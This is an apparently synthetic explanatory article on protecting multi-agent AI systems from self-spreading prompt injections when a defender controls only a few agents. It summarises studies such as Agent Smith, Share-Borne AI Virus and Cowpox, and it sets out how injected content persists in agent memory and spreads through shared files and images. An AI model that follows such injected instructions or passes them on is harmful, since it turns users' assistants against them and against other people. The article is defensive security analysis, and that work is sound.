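# Limited defender access: protecting multi-agent AI systems from spreading attacks when only a few agents can be controlled

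## How attacks spread between agents, and what a threat model says about the defender

Limited defender access is the assumption, in security analysis, that a defender can inspect or change only a small part of a multi-agent AI system. In such a system, many AI programs exchange messages, files or other content. The assumption matters most for propagating attacks, in which malicious content makes a program misbehave and pass the content on. An attacker who reaches one program may therefore reach most of them. A defence that works for someone who runs every program may not help a defender who runs only five.

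An agent is a program in which an AI model plans, uses tools and keeps memory while it works on a task. The model takes in text, and sometimes images, and produces text. The surrounding program turns some of that text into actions, such as saving a file or sending a message. Memory is whatever the program keeps from one task to the next. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) describes personal assistants whose memory includes a long-term memory file, daily notes, task lists that the program consults on a schedule, and instruction files that it loads when a session starts. Many agents load only part of their memory at a time. They use retrieval, which scores the stored items for relevance to the current task and picks the best match.

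*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of attacks that travel in ordinary files, gives an example. Alice asks her assistant to summarise a report and later to draft a handover document from the same material. Bob's assistant then reads the handover document. A sentence in the report can reach Bob's assistant this way, even though the two assistants never exchange a message and neither Alice nor Bob would say they had built a multi-agent system. No single person is in charge of the whole route.

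### How content moves from one agent to the next

Language models receive their instructions and the material they read as one stream of text, and they do not reliably distinguish the two. A sentence in a report can therefore act as a command, which security researchers call a prompt injection. An ordinary prompt injection stops having an effect when the current task ends. To spread, the injected content has to remain in the agent's memory or files, be read by the model again later, and get into something that another agent will read.

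Zha and Wang describe this as a sequence in which an agent writes tainted content to a file, a later read puts that content into the model's context, and the model then takes a risky action. They conclude that reading can threaten a system's integrity, because hostile text can change which action a language model chooses next. Older security practice treats writing as the main threat to integrity and reading as a matter of confidentiality. In their tests on three open-source agent frameworks, the content made three successive hops between different frameworks with no human action after the first exposure.

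Commercial software has the same weakness. Joos (2026), in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, reports Håkon Måløy's finding that Microsoft Copilot for Word would follow instructions invisible to a human reader in a source document and copy them into the new document it was writing. The new document then passed the instructions on to the next in the same way. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March 2026. Two attempted fixes failed, and Måløy published after 144 days with the problem still unresolved.

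Attacks can also spread through open persuasion. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied goals and ideologies that one agent passes to others this way. Infected agents also wrote the ideas into files, so the ideas survived a reset of the agents' working context. Agents explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas did not adopt them. This result is encouraging, but much less so for a defender who cannot put a warning into every agent's instructions.

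### The Agent Smith simulation

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), an early and much larger demonstration, simulated agents that chat in pairs about images. Each agent ran LLaVA-1.5, an open model that handles both text and images, and had an invented personality, a record of its last three exchanges and an album of ten images. In every round, the simulation randomly split the agents into questioners and answerers and paired them. The questioner wrote a short plan, and a retrieval step picked the image in its album that best matched the plan. The questioner then sent the image and a question about it to its partner, which answered and saved a copy of the image in its own album. If the album was full, the new image replaced the oldest one.

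The attacker placed one altered image in one agent's album. Retrieval tended to pick that image whatever the plan was, and an agent that looked at it tended to produce a harmful sentence fixed in advance. Because the questioner's image was always added to the answerer's album, a single chat could turn one carrier into two without further action by the attacker.

With 256 agents and short, fairly uniform conversations, the currently infected share (the share of agents misbehaving at a given moment) was 14% at round 8, 91% at round 16 and 99% at round 24. The ever-infected share, which counts every agent infected at least once so far, was slightly higher. An attacker who could compromise only one agent per round would have reached 12.5% of them by round 32.

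The paper's best-known claim is that a single image can take over a million agents. The million-agent run started with the image in 1,024 albums to save computing time, and 96% of the agents were misbehaving at round 22. The claim therefore rests partly on extrapolation, but the extrapolation is plausible. By the paper's formula, spreading from one carrier to 1,024 would add about fourteen rounds under ideal conditions for the attacker.

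The simulation's lasting contribution is the mathematics that came with it. Much of the setup is artificial. Real agents do not meet at random to discuss pictures, and LLaVA-1.5 is now an old and weak model. Gu and colleagues also tried placing plain written instructions in an agent's chat history, but these did not infect any agents.

### The spread equation

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cowpox*, who later built a defence for the same simulated system, write the equation as follows:

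dr/dt = βr(1 − r)/2 − γr

Here t is the chat round, and r is the share of agents carrying the malicious image in that round. Beta (β) is the probability that a questioner carrying the image passes it to a clean answerer in one chat. Gamma (γ) is the probability that a carrier loses the image in a given round, which happens in the simulation when newer pictures push it out of the album.

Each term comes from counting carriers. With N agents, there are N/2 chats per round. In a random chat, the questioner is a carrier with probability r and the answerer is clean with probability 1 − r, so the chat creates a new carrier with probability βr(1 − r). Multiplying by N/2 chats and dividing by N agents gives the growth in the share of carriers per round, βr(1 − r)/2. A fraction γ of carriers also recovers each round, which lowers the share by γr.

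To see where this leads, take r out as a common factor:

dr/dt = r × [(β/2 − γ) − (β/2)r]

If β is below 2γ, the bracket is negative for every positive r, so the share of carriers shrinks from any starting point and the attack dies out. At β = 2γ it still dies out, but more slowly. If β is above 2γ, the bracket is positive while r is small and reaches zero at r = 1 − 2γ/β. The share rises below that level and falls above it, so the system settles there. The number of agents the attacker compromised at the start affects how long this takes, but not the final level.

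Gu and colleagues illustrate the equation with default values of β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1. Twice γ is 0.2, which is below 0.8, so the attack persists, and the lasting level is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. The share of agents carrying the image stays at three quarters, even though every carrier recovers now and then. If a carrier misbehaves 95% of the time, the currently infected share settles at about 71%, and the remaining 4% or so carry the image without symptoms. To end the outbreak, a defender would have to raise γ from 0.1 to 0.4, lower β from 0.8 to 0.2, or combine smaller changes to both. Changes that fall short of this reduce the share of carriers but don't end the outbreak. Doubling the recovery rate to 0.2, for instance, still leaves half the agents carrying the image.

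The equation also explains why the image spreads so fast. While carriers are rare, their share grows by a constant factor each round, doubling about every 2.3 rounds with these values. The time to reach a given share from one carrier therefore rises with the logarithm of the number of agents. Half the population carries the image after about 20 rounds if there are 256 agents, and after about 47 if there are a million. The second population is almost four thousand times larger, but the spread takes less than two and a half times as long, so size gives a system very little protection.

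Gu and colleagues checked the equation against simulated spread among 16,384 agents and found a close fit. The simulation used the same random pairing and constant rates as the equation, so the fit is better evidence that the algebra is correct than that the equation describes real systems. The experiments with real models support the equation more loosely. In one of their settings, cutting the album from ten images to two, which makes agents forget sooner and so should raise γ, reduced the share of agents currently infected at round 16 from 78% to 54%.

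### Shared documents in 2026

*Share-Borne AI Virus* tests whether attacks still spread when nobody has connected the agents. Each simulated user has one assistant, which runs in the personal-assistant software OpenClaw and has its own private workspace and memory file. The assistants act only when their users ask them to read, write or edit something. The attacker plants content in a document and waits for it to enter an assistant's memory, reappear in a later document, and reach the next assistant. The attacker's goals ranged from planting a false user preference for Coca-Cola to making the assistant repeatedly run software of the attacker's choice.

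The researchers first ran 36 small groups of 3 to 12 people, with one poisoned document in each group. They then ran three groups of 30 people for up to 60 time steps. Each of these larger groups started with three poisoned documents, held by different people. Every assistant in a group used the same model.

| Model | Small groups: average share of assistants infected | Groups of 30: range of shares infected |
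|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 90–100% (range shared with DeepSeek-V4-Pro) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 90–100% (range shared with GPT-OSS-120B) |

"Infected" here means that the assistant took up the attacker's goal. This is a looser test than the one in Agent Smith, which required an exact harmful sentence. The figures for the larger groups come from one run per model in each group, twelve runs in all, so the ranges are rough, but the models rank in the same order in both settings.

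The attack spread differently than in Agent Smith. Infections in the groups of 30 grew roughly in a straight line, by about one assistant every two time steps, whereas the spread equation predicts repeated doubling. This is because people share documents only when they have a reason to. In the small groups, a clean assistant that opened a document met the malicious content between 18% and 55% of the time, depending on the model. Once it did, it adopted the goal in 69% of cases for GPT-5.6 Luna and in practically all cases for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Assistants hardly ever recovered, and the researchers found no measurable loss from memory over 15 time steps. The equation's γ was therefore close to zero, and the attack was slowed mainly by a shortage of contacts.

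The contacts were also uneven. Across the twelve larger runs, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody else, while the most prolific fifth caused 69% of the transmissions. In one run, a single document directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps, and 22 of the 30 infections traced back to it. Such documents complicate recovery, because an assistant can catch the same content again from a file still in circulation after its memory is wiped.

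Two features of the study limit how widely its results apply. First, the main version of the attack relies on an outside service, run by the attacker, that restores the malicious content each time an assistant sends it a document. Strict control of outgoing connections would block this. In a test without the service, on a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the attack still spread, but one poisoned document infected only 21% of assistants on average. Second, finding wording that worked took considerable effort, with 109 trial runs for GPT-OSS-120B and 4,002 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers gave up on a stronger model, Grok 4.6, after 571 runs because of the cost, and they did not try the strongest assistants available.

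It is therefore still unclear whether better training will close the gap. OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, to produce prompt injections, used them in the training of GPT-5.6, and reports that GPT-5.6 became highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 Luna, which belongs to that generation, was the most resistant of the four models in the table, but an attack that did not come from GPT-Red still succeeded against more than half of each of its 30-person groups. Such attacks may not need a human designer. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a separate OpenAI report of injections that emerged during adversarial training and copied themselves into emails, files and Slack messages, though they had no effect outside simulated tools.

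### What a threat model is for

A threat model is the part of a security analysis that states what the attacker and the defender know, control and want. Without one, a claim that a defence "stops the attack" is unclear, because the outcome depends on how strong the attacker is and how much of the system the defender can control. Readers can also use the threat model to judge whether a result applies to their own system, by checking whether the same assumptions hold.

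Researchers usually describe the attacker in more detail than the defender. Zha and Wang's threat model describes the agents' setting, then has separate headings for the attacker's capabilities, constraints and objectives. It has no heading for the defender, although the paper proposes a defence that changes how agents handle their files and memory, which someone must have the right to do. In the training of GPT-Red, each environment's threat model specifies what counts as success and what the attacking model can control, such as part of a web page or the body of an email. OpenAI, as the defender, could retrain the model under attack, so perhaps it had little reason to specify its own powers. *Share-Borne AI Virus* specifies that its attacker cannot see private memories or choose users' tasks. Its suggested defences include screening what assistants write to memory and restricting the outside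 addresses they can contact, but it does not say whether one party could do both.

The imbalance is understandable, because a paper about an attack has to show that the attack needs little, and so it lists every power the attacker lacks. It addresses the defender only near the end, in its recommendations. This makes it hard to tell whether a recommendation is feasible. For example, Gu and colleagues observe that any defence that brings β down to 2γ or less will provably end the outbreak, and they leave the design of such a defence as an open problem. But β and γ describe the whole population, so the condition sets a target for the average agent and doesn't specify whose agents the defender may change.

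Wu and colleagues do specify the defender's access. Their attacker has white-box access to one agent, meaning full knowledge of its workings, and can write to that agent's memory. The attacker also knows which model the system uses and the exact parameters of the retrieval step, but has no access to any other agent. Their defender has "full access to a very small number of agents" and knows the memory, underlying model and retrieval system of each. They justify the limit in one sentence, by pointing to systems that might contain millions of agents on phones and vehicles. The threat model does not give a number for "very small" or specify which agents the defender can access.

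This restriction is severe under the spread equation. With the earlier values, ending the outbreak by recovery alone requires raising the average γ from 0.1 to 0.4. Even if a defender controlled three of 256 agents and those three dropped the malicious image in the round after receiving it, the average would rise only to about 0.11. The defender therefore has to change what happens inside agents it does not control. Wu and colleagues try to do this by having the few defended agents release harmless content that the others pass along and that displaces the malicious image.

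## Why a defender may control only a few agents

In their paper's introduction, Wu and colleagues give two practical reasons for the limit. Running a defence on every agent in a large system could take too much computation, and the defender may be unable to modify some agents' source code. Their remark about phones and vehicles implies a third reason, that most of the agents belong to somebody else. There are two more reasons from the history of computer security. Owners who could install a protection often put it off or never hear of it, and a defender who alters another person's machine without permission may break the law.

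These reasons support different limits. In most of Wu and colleagues' tests, the defender controlled 4 of 128 agents, about 3%, and in other runs it controlled between 1 and 16. The argument about source code shows only that the defender cannot control some agents, and it might still control the other 90%. So it matters both whether a reason holds in a given system and how small a share of the agents it leaves to the defender.

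### Agents that belong to other parties

How much ownership limits a defender depends on who else has agents in the system. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, sorts multi-agent systems into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

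Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and can impose rules on all of them. For example, an insurer might run one agent that sorts incoming claims and another that assesses them. If a malicious instruction in a claim form spreads from the sorting agent to the assessing agent, the insurer can inspect both agents, clear their memories and shut them down. We would need a special reason to assume that the insurer controls only one of them. Buying the agents from a supplier isn't such a reason, because Reid and colleagues treat an organisation and its supplier as joint deployers of a single agent.

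Exchanging content with an outside agent does not by itself put a system in this tier. Suppose a customer has her own assistant fill in the claim form. The insurer does not govern that assistant, and Reid and colleagues warn that such a system can fail in all the ways that systems with several owners do. But the insurer still has full access to its own agents and lacks access only to the customer's, which is quite different from controlling a few agents scattered through a large population. A single company can also contain several authorities. Reid and colleagues count a division or even a team as an organisation if it governs its own agents, so a company's security staff may need another department's agreement before they change that department's agents.

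Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment and follow agreed rules. One example is an open-source software project whose contributors use coding agents. The maintainers can reject contributions or set conditions for them, but they cannot log in to a contributor's computer and clear the coding agent's memory. Reid and colleagues group countermeasures against malicious instructions that spread between agents according to who can apply them. Each organisation can filter what its own agents send and receive, and can reduce their permissions. The agreed rules can require members to test the joint system with a deliberately compromised agent in it. Whoever runs the shared infrastructure can confine traffic to monitored channels and label data with its origin.

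Limited access is a reasonable assumption in this tier, but whether a member controls only "a very small number" of agents depends on the size of the group. If all members run equally many agents, each of two partners controls half of them. The group would need 32 members for each to control only 3%, the share in Wu and colleagues' tests. The members could also all agree to install the same protection, and coverage (the share of agents that are defended) might approach 100% even though nobody controls every agent.

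In open environments, agents meet without any common authority. Personal assistants built on OpenClaw check their users in for flights and deal with companies' customer-service systems, but they have no register of acceptable counterparties. Nobody can require every owner to install a protection, and common standards exist only where people adopt them voluntarily, so, as Reid and colleagues put it, "coverage of the agent population is incomplete by construction". A defender who owns five of a million assistants can change only those five, so the assumption of very limited access is accurate. Such a defender can also expect attacks. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 attempted prompt injections in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, although the count does not show how many succeeded.

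A system can change tier while running. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security company Zenity Labs used a prompt injection to make an OpenClaw agent set up a new chat connection. The agent then accepted Telegram messages from a bot the attacker controlled. An organisation may therefore govern every agent at launch but not later.

The tiers do not show how common each situation is. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies and found that, as of mid-2026, few organisations deliberately connect agents to one another. Most business agents either do internal work that a person can check or perform narrow tasks for customers. The strongest case for limited access therefore concerns a kind of system that is still unusual in business, though consumer assistants are already of this kind.

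### Code that the defender cannot change

An agent's owner often did not write its code. Reid and colleagues describe a growing market in which organisations that lack the expertise to develop their own agents buy them as a service or build them on a supplier's platform. For example, only Microsoft could repair the weakness that Måløy found in Copilot for Word. Its fixes failed, so even access to the code is not always enough.

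Even without access to an agent's code, a buyer can usually withdraw its permission to send email, restrict the services it connects to, or stop using it. Whether these steps help depends on the attack. Removing permissions reduces the harm an infected agent can do. Stopping the spread may require more, because the image in Agent Smith spreads by being selected during retrieval, and a supplier may not let customers change how retrieval works.

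How many agents a defender can control also depends on who the defender is. A million phone assistants may each have a different owner but share one supplier, which can probably update all of them, while each owner can reach only one. Wu and colleagues use phones and vehicles to explain why a defender's access is small, but the same examples suggest very wide access if the defender is the company that maintains the software.

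### What it costs to protect every agent

If one company owns every agent and can change all of them, computing costs alone probably won't limit it to defending only a few, because the cost of protection grows in proportion to the cost of running the agents.

The Agent Smith simulation gives a rough estimate of how much computing it would take to check every agent's answers. In each chat, the model writes a plan, a question and an answer. Wu and colleagues' defended agents add a check, in which the same model reads an answer and replies "yes" or "no" to whether it looks harmful. Checking every answer would add a fourth, very short text to each chat, so the amount of computing might rise by a third at most, whether there are 128 agents or a million. Generating the cure image takes more work, but a company with access to every album could simply delete the malicious image instead.

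Wu and colleagues also ran all their simulated agents on one shared model, partly to save computing resources. A company that did the same could place the check beside the model and examine every agent's output there. In this respect, their simulation doesn't match the threat model well, in which agents run on devices all over the world.

Other drawbacks, such as false alarms, are harder to dismiss. When Wu and colleagues tested their check on a mixture of harmful and harmless answers, 2.8% of all the answers were harmless ones that it wrongly flagged. At that rate, checking all 64 answers per round in a clean system of 128 agents would produce nearly two false alarms every round, while defending only four agents would produce about one every 18 rounds. The rate among harmless answers alone must be somewhat higher, since the test set also included harmful ones. Wu and colleagues give the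 small number of defended agents as a reason not to worry about wrongly flagged images. An owner who wanted to protect every agent would need a detector that raised fewer false alarms.

Agents also take more work to defend when they differ from one another. In 2003, US federal agencies were struggling to install a security patch, a small correction to existing software, on all their computers. Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003) quotes an official, Sallie McDonald, who blamed the delay partly on non-standardised machines, which staff often had to deal with one by one. A company with hundreds of different agents would face the same problem, while a company running a million copies of one agent could test a single change and apply it to every copy.

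The experience of the US Department of Veterans Affairs suggests that a determined owner can install defenses throughout a very large system. In August 2003, two computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, disrupted the department's network for two days. Officials then installed automatic patching to protect all 300,000 of its PCs, and Nextgov's *Plugging security holes* (2004) reports that later worms did comparatively little damage there. Office PCs are easier to patch than a mixed collection of AI agents, but most companies probably run far fewer than 300,000 agents today.

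An owner may decide that protecting every agent is not worth the money. Reid and colleagues accept that an organisation might apply fewer controls where the possible harm is minor. But the owner can reverse that spending decision in an emergency, as the Department of Veterans Affairs did. If one company runs the whole system, cost can explain why some agents lack protection, but it rarely prevents the company from reaching them.

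### Owners who delay, decline or forget

Microsoft announced a serious flaw in Windows and released a patch for it on 16 July 2003. The Blaster worm began exploiting the flaw 26 days later and reportedly infected more than 120,000 unpatched computers in its first 36 hours (Dacey, 2003, *Information Security*, General Accounting Office testimony to the US Congress).

Some owners had good reasons to delay patching. The US Navy was still testing the patch when a second worm, Welchia, arrived through the same flaw on 18 August. A Navy captain explained in Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) that the Navy tested each patch before installing it widely because earlier ones had caused problems. The Internal Revenue Service had not finished installing the patch either, even though it used automated tools. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, managers ordered staff on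 16 July to install the patch, but many machines still did not have it a month later.

All three were single owners with authority over their own machines. Even when one owner has authority over every agent, then, an analyst can fairly assume that some agents are unprotected when an attack arrives. The analyst should also allow for the owner protecting more agents over time, and the outcome depends on whether the attack or the protection spreads faster. The image in Agent Smith took 24 rounds to infect nearly every agent, which is not long if the owner's staff are still testing a fix.

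Gaps can last much longer where each owner decides alone. In early 2021, hackers broke into many organisations' email servers through flaws in Microsoft Exchange. Owners removed the intruders' programs from thousands of servers, but hundreds of servers still had them at the end of March, after Microsoft had released patches and detection tools. The Justice Department (2021) thought the remaining owners were unable to remove them. People who run personal AI assistants may do worse than the owners of email servers. Reid and colleagues point out that consumers approve their own use of such agents, with no risk or compliance department to slow them down, and may never have considered the danger.

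Owners' neglect of this kind tends to leave a defender with partial coverage, though that coverage is often quite high. Owners seem to have cleaned most of the infected Exchange servers without outside help, since thousands were cleaned and hundreds remained infected. Dacey notes that many of the federal agencies reporting their progress in the summer of 2003 had patched every system. Uptake of a new protection for AI agents could be far lower, particularly if no supplier installs it automatically. But deriving a figure like 3% from owners' neglect requires evidence about how many people install that particular protection.

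### Permission to alter someone else's system

Welchia's author apparently meant it to help. Without the owners' permission, the worm entered Windows machines through the same flaw as Blaster, removed Blaster if present, and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Dacey testified that it also generated so much traffic that it effectively cut off service in the networks it infected. Media reports listed parts of the Departments of Defense and Veterans Affairs among the victims.

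Welchia hit the Navy and Marine Corps network especially hard. Route Fifty reported that web services for 50,000 PCs came close to a standstill. The Navy's antivirus software had already kept Blaster out, so Welchia had few infections to remove there, and the Navy had been preparing to roll out the patch itself that same week. Captain Chris Christopher, the network's staff director, called the result "an unintentional denial-of-service attack", according to Nextgov. The security researcher Weaver (2003) wrote on the Bugtraq mailing list that the episode should have put an end to the idea of defensive worms.

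US authorities have since removed malicious software from private machines, but with a court's approval and by much narrower means. The hackers who attacked Exchange servers in 2021 had left behind web shells, small programs that let an intruder control a server remotely. The Washington Times (2021) reported that a magistrate in Houston authorised the FBI to remove them. The FBI sent a command through each web shell that made the server delete only that web shell. The Justice Department said that the FBI had removed web shells from hundreds of computers, but had not patched the servers or searched them for other malware. According to TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers*, the owners had not consented or been warned. The FBI tried to notify them afterwards by email or through their internet providers.

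The removal of PlugX, completed in January 2025, is a closer parallel to attacks that spread between agents, because this version of the malware copied itself through USB drives. Infected computers contacted a single IP address for instructions. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over that address (for $7, according to The Record) and found between 90,000 and 100,000 IP addresses contacting it every day. PlugX had a built-in command that made it delete itself, so Sekoia had the technical means to clean tens of thousands of strangers' computers.

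Sekoia did not have permission to clean the infected computers. In the Botconf presentation *Unplugging PlugX*, its researchers explained that the legal issues led them to an idea they called sovereign disinfection. Sekoia later built a portal where each participating country could choose which networks to clean, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* describes. In the United States, the FBI tested the delete command and confirmed that it did not affect the computers' legitimate functions. It then obtained nine warrants, the first in August 2024. By the time the last expired on 3 January 2025, the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks, according to the Justice Department. The department added that owners typically did not know their machines were infected. The FBI notified them through their internet providers.

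The need for permission can greatly reduce a defender's reach, as figures from other countries show. Sekoia had seen infected machines in more than 170 countries. Ten countries set up a legal framework and ran clean-ups, which targeted 5,539 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation*. Adding the American total gives fewer than 10,000, roughly a tenth of the addresses that had been contacting Sekoia each day. The comparison is loose, since many computers can share one address and the daily figure may have fallen by then. Even so, Sekoia could send a command to nearly all the active machines, but the authorities approved this for only a small minority.

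### What this implies for a cure that spreads

Like Welchia, the harmless image that Wu and colleagues' defended agents release as a cure moves from one owner's system to the next without the owners' permission, and nobody can list beforehand whose agents will store it. The American warrants covered deleting a known program from machines in one country, whereas a cure adds something new, and the agents' conversations determine where it goes.

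The cure should be much less disruptive than Welchia, which did its damage by flooding networks, because the cure image travels in messages that the agents would have sent anyway. However, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that agents' conversations may become monotonous as the same few cure images circulate, and an owner who never agreed to the cure might reasonably object to that.

A defender may need permission to send the cure, because it works by the same method as the attack. The defender adjusts an image until the retrieval step selects it over the malicious one. If planting such an image is an intrusion when an attacker does it, good intentions may not be enough to make it lawful for a defender. One could argue that no permission is needed, since the defender breaks into nothing and someone who lets an assistant accept pictures from strangers has arguably agreed to receive whatever arrives.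 The Exchange and PlugX operations do not settle the question, because they involved deleting programs from computers, not sending content that an agent accepts in an ordinary message.

There is a decent moral case for acting without each owner's consent, since an infected machine endangers other people. Schneier made this argument in *Internet Quarantines* (2010), which discusses a Microsoft executive's proposal to cut infected computers off from the internet. He compared the proposal to requiring drivers to hold a licence and cars to pass inspections. His main worry was who would decide. A corporate network's owner can decide for that network, but the internet has no equivalent authority, and people whom a provider cuts off by mistake need somewhere to appeal. He also asked whether some people might have a legitimate reason not to patch their machines. The Navy arguably had one, since it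 was testing a patch that might have broken something.

Organisations under federated governance could deal with this in advance through an agreement that names who may release a cure, requires them to test it first, and gives members a way to complain. A company that governs every agent can give itself permission, but it has little use for a cure that spreads because it can clean each agent directly. The cure would be most useful in open environments, where nobody can consent on everyone's behalf. If a threat model limits the defender's access because the other agents are someone else's property, the analyst must explain why the defender may write to that property anyway.

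## The kinds of access a defender can have

Suppose two defenders each control four agents in a large system. The first can read and rewrite everything in its agents and knows which retrieval software all the other agents run. The second can only switch its agents off. Both have "access to a few agents", but only the first could try to release a cure.

An access profile describes a defender's position more fully. It records:

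- the number of agents the defender controls;
- who chooses those agents;
- the defender's rights on each one, such as reading its records, editing its memory, changing its model or disconnecting it;
- sight of the messages that other agents exchange;
- knowledge of the contact network, the map of which agents receive content from which others;
- knowledge of other agents' components, such as their models and retrieval systems;
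- influence on other agents through ordinary messages;
- time of entry, meaning how far the attack has gone when the defender can first act.

Who chooses the agents matters because some agents pass on far more content than others. A defender who can choose freely might pick agents that send content to many others, while one who relies on volunteers gets only the agents whose owners sign up. Those may be the most careful owners, whose agents needed the least help.

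A defender may hold a powerful right over an agent but lack a lesser one. A company that rents an assistant can usually cancel it but may be unable to read its memory. The supplier might be able to change the model in every assistant it has sold, yet have contracts that forbid it to open any customer's files. The profile also has to separate what a defender is able to do from what it is allowed to do. Sekoia could have sent tens of thousands of computers a command to delete PlugX, but it needed each country's agreement first.

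A defender who controls an agent can read that agent's conversations, which may be a tiny part of the traffic. In the Agent Smith simulation, 128 agents hold 64 chats per round, so a defender with four agents sees at most four chats. Suppose one other agent carries the malicious image. It can pass the image on only when it is the questioner, which happens in half of the rounds, and its partner has a 4/127 chance of being one of the defender's agents. The defender therefore has at most a 1.6% chance of receiving the image in a given round. Someone who could read all 64 chats but controlled no agents would have up to a 50% chance of seeing it sent.

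A contact network can be a map of possible paths or a record of actual transfers. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a Tencent study, separates the two by counting a path as a contact in its model only when one agent takes in content from another. In Agent Smith, any agent can meet any other, so a complete map of possible paths would not help the defender predict who will receive the image next.

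An outsider's influence depends on how the receiving agents handle what it sends. An assistant that saves notes on every incoming file gives outsiders more influence than one that keeps no notes. Defenders also gain access at very different times. A company that sets up its own agents can act before they exchange any messages, whereas the security firm Sekoia stepped in after the PlugX worm had spread widely.

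### What published defences assume

Researchers have proposed defences that need very different kinds of access. Besides Cowpox, the spreading cure from Wu, Zhang and colleagues, five others show the range:

- Foresight-Guided Local Purification (FLP), from Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, has agents check themselves for infection and delete what they find.
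- BlindGuard, from Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, looks for agents whose replies are out of line with the rest.
- INFA-Guard, from Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-GUARD*, also tries to tell the original attackers from the agents they have infected.
- False-memory vaccination, from Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, gives agents an invented memory of having handled a malicious message safely.
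- Message tagging, from Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, marks agents' replies so that other agents can tell them from a user's instructions.

The table lists what each one requires of the defender.

| Defence | Agents within reach | Rights on each | Sight of messages | Other knowledge | Time of entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowpox | Very few (4 of 128 in most tests) | Full access | Own agents' chats | Own agents' model and retrieval system, which all agents share in the main tests | Before the attack reaches a defended agent |
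| FLP | All | Read and edit chat history and image album | Each agent's own chats | How agents behave in a clean system | Before an infected agent's next chat |
| BlindGuard | All | Cut an agent's links | Every agent's replies | Contact network; records from clean systems | After the first replies, before agents pass them on |
| INFA-Guard | All | Replace an agent; rewrite its replies | Every reply and every exchange between agents | Contact network; training records that label attackers and infected agents | After at least one round of dialogue |
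| False-memory vaccination | All | Insert a first memory | None | None about the network or the particular attack | Before the agents start work |
| Message tagging | All whose replies other agents read | Add a marker to replies | None | None about the network | Before a reply reaches the next agent |

Of the six, only Cowpox leaves most agents unmodified and therefore has to work mainly through ordinary messages. One version of the false memory encourages agents to warn each other, but every agent in those tests already had the memory.

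Even the defences in the table that cover every agent need very different rights. Vaccination needs permission to write one item to each agent's memory, once. INFA-Guard's defender replaces a suspected attacker by copying in another agent's model, role, memory and tools, which amounts to full control of both agents. A firm might well grant an outside security contractor the access that vaccination needs but refuse the access that INFA-Guard needs.

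It is reasonable to assume that a defender can reach every agent in the systems researchers used to test these defences. Peigné and colleagues simulated a chemistry laboratory with seven agents. Miao and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues also tested larger systems, but none had more than 50 agents. A single organisation could own all the agents in a system of that size, unlike those in a large population of personal assistants.

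Test conditions can also give a defender knowledge that a real one would lack. Miao and colleagues put exactly three compromised agents in each simulated system, then had BlindGuard flag the three agents it rated most suspicious, but a real defender would not be told how many agents were compromised. An analyst filling in an access profile should therefore read the experimental set-up as well as the threat model.

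### Two meanings of "limited"

The Cowpox threat model severely limits how many agents the defender controls but allows it extensive knowledge. In the main tests, the defender has full access to only four of the 128 agents, but all of them share the same model and the same encoder, the component that turns images and text into numbers for retrieval to compare. Knowing the encoder that every agent uses helps the defender greatly, because the cure has to outscore the malicious image in the albums of agents that the defender cannot inspect.

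A shared model makes the defender's task harder, as Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue, because an attack spreads more easily when all agents are alike. But a cure also spreads more easily among such agents.

Another test used mixed agents, each randomly assigned one of two models and one of two encoders. If both encoders were equally likely, a defender with four agents would have working copies of both 87.5% of the time. So even this test probably leaves the defender knowing most of what it needs. If the agents used ten different encoders, four agents could cover at most four of them.

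The assumption could still be realistic. The main encoder in the tests, CLIP, is openly available, so anyone who learns that a system uses it can download the exact parameters without controlling any agents. A defender might learn this from a supplier's documentation. But that depends on how much suppliers publish, and controlling only a few agents doesn't make it more likely.

FLP has the opposite combination, needing little access to each agent but running on all of them. Ma and colleagues write that their defender needs no special privileges over the system as a whole and has "limited access to local agents". But each agent runs the defence on itself, so a system of 128 agents needs 128 installations. "Local" here means that each check uses the agent's own chat history and album, not that the defender reaches only a few agents.

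Even the information an agent uses to decide whether it is infected is not wholly local. The agent compares its behaviour with thresholds that Ma and colleagues derive from clean systems, so someone must first run a comparable system without an attack, measure it and distribute the results. If agents' normal behaviour changes, someone must also update the thresholds.

The word "access" is also ambiguous. Ma and colleagues state that the defender does not access the agents' models or retrieval modules, yet each agent must run both to carry out the check. These statements are compatible if "access" means inspecting or changing a component. But an owner who rents an agent through a web service may not have permission to run extra queries, so the profile should list running a component as a separate right.

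A defender with full control of four agents could use Cowpox but could not use FLP as its designers tested it. A supplier who can edit every customer's album but doesn't know the encoder might be able to use FLP but unable to produce the Cowpox cure. Each defender has access that the other lacks. Ma and colleagues compare the two defences' infection rates, but this comparison helps a defender choose between them only if that defender could deploy both.

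### Owning agents without seeing what they share

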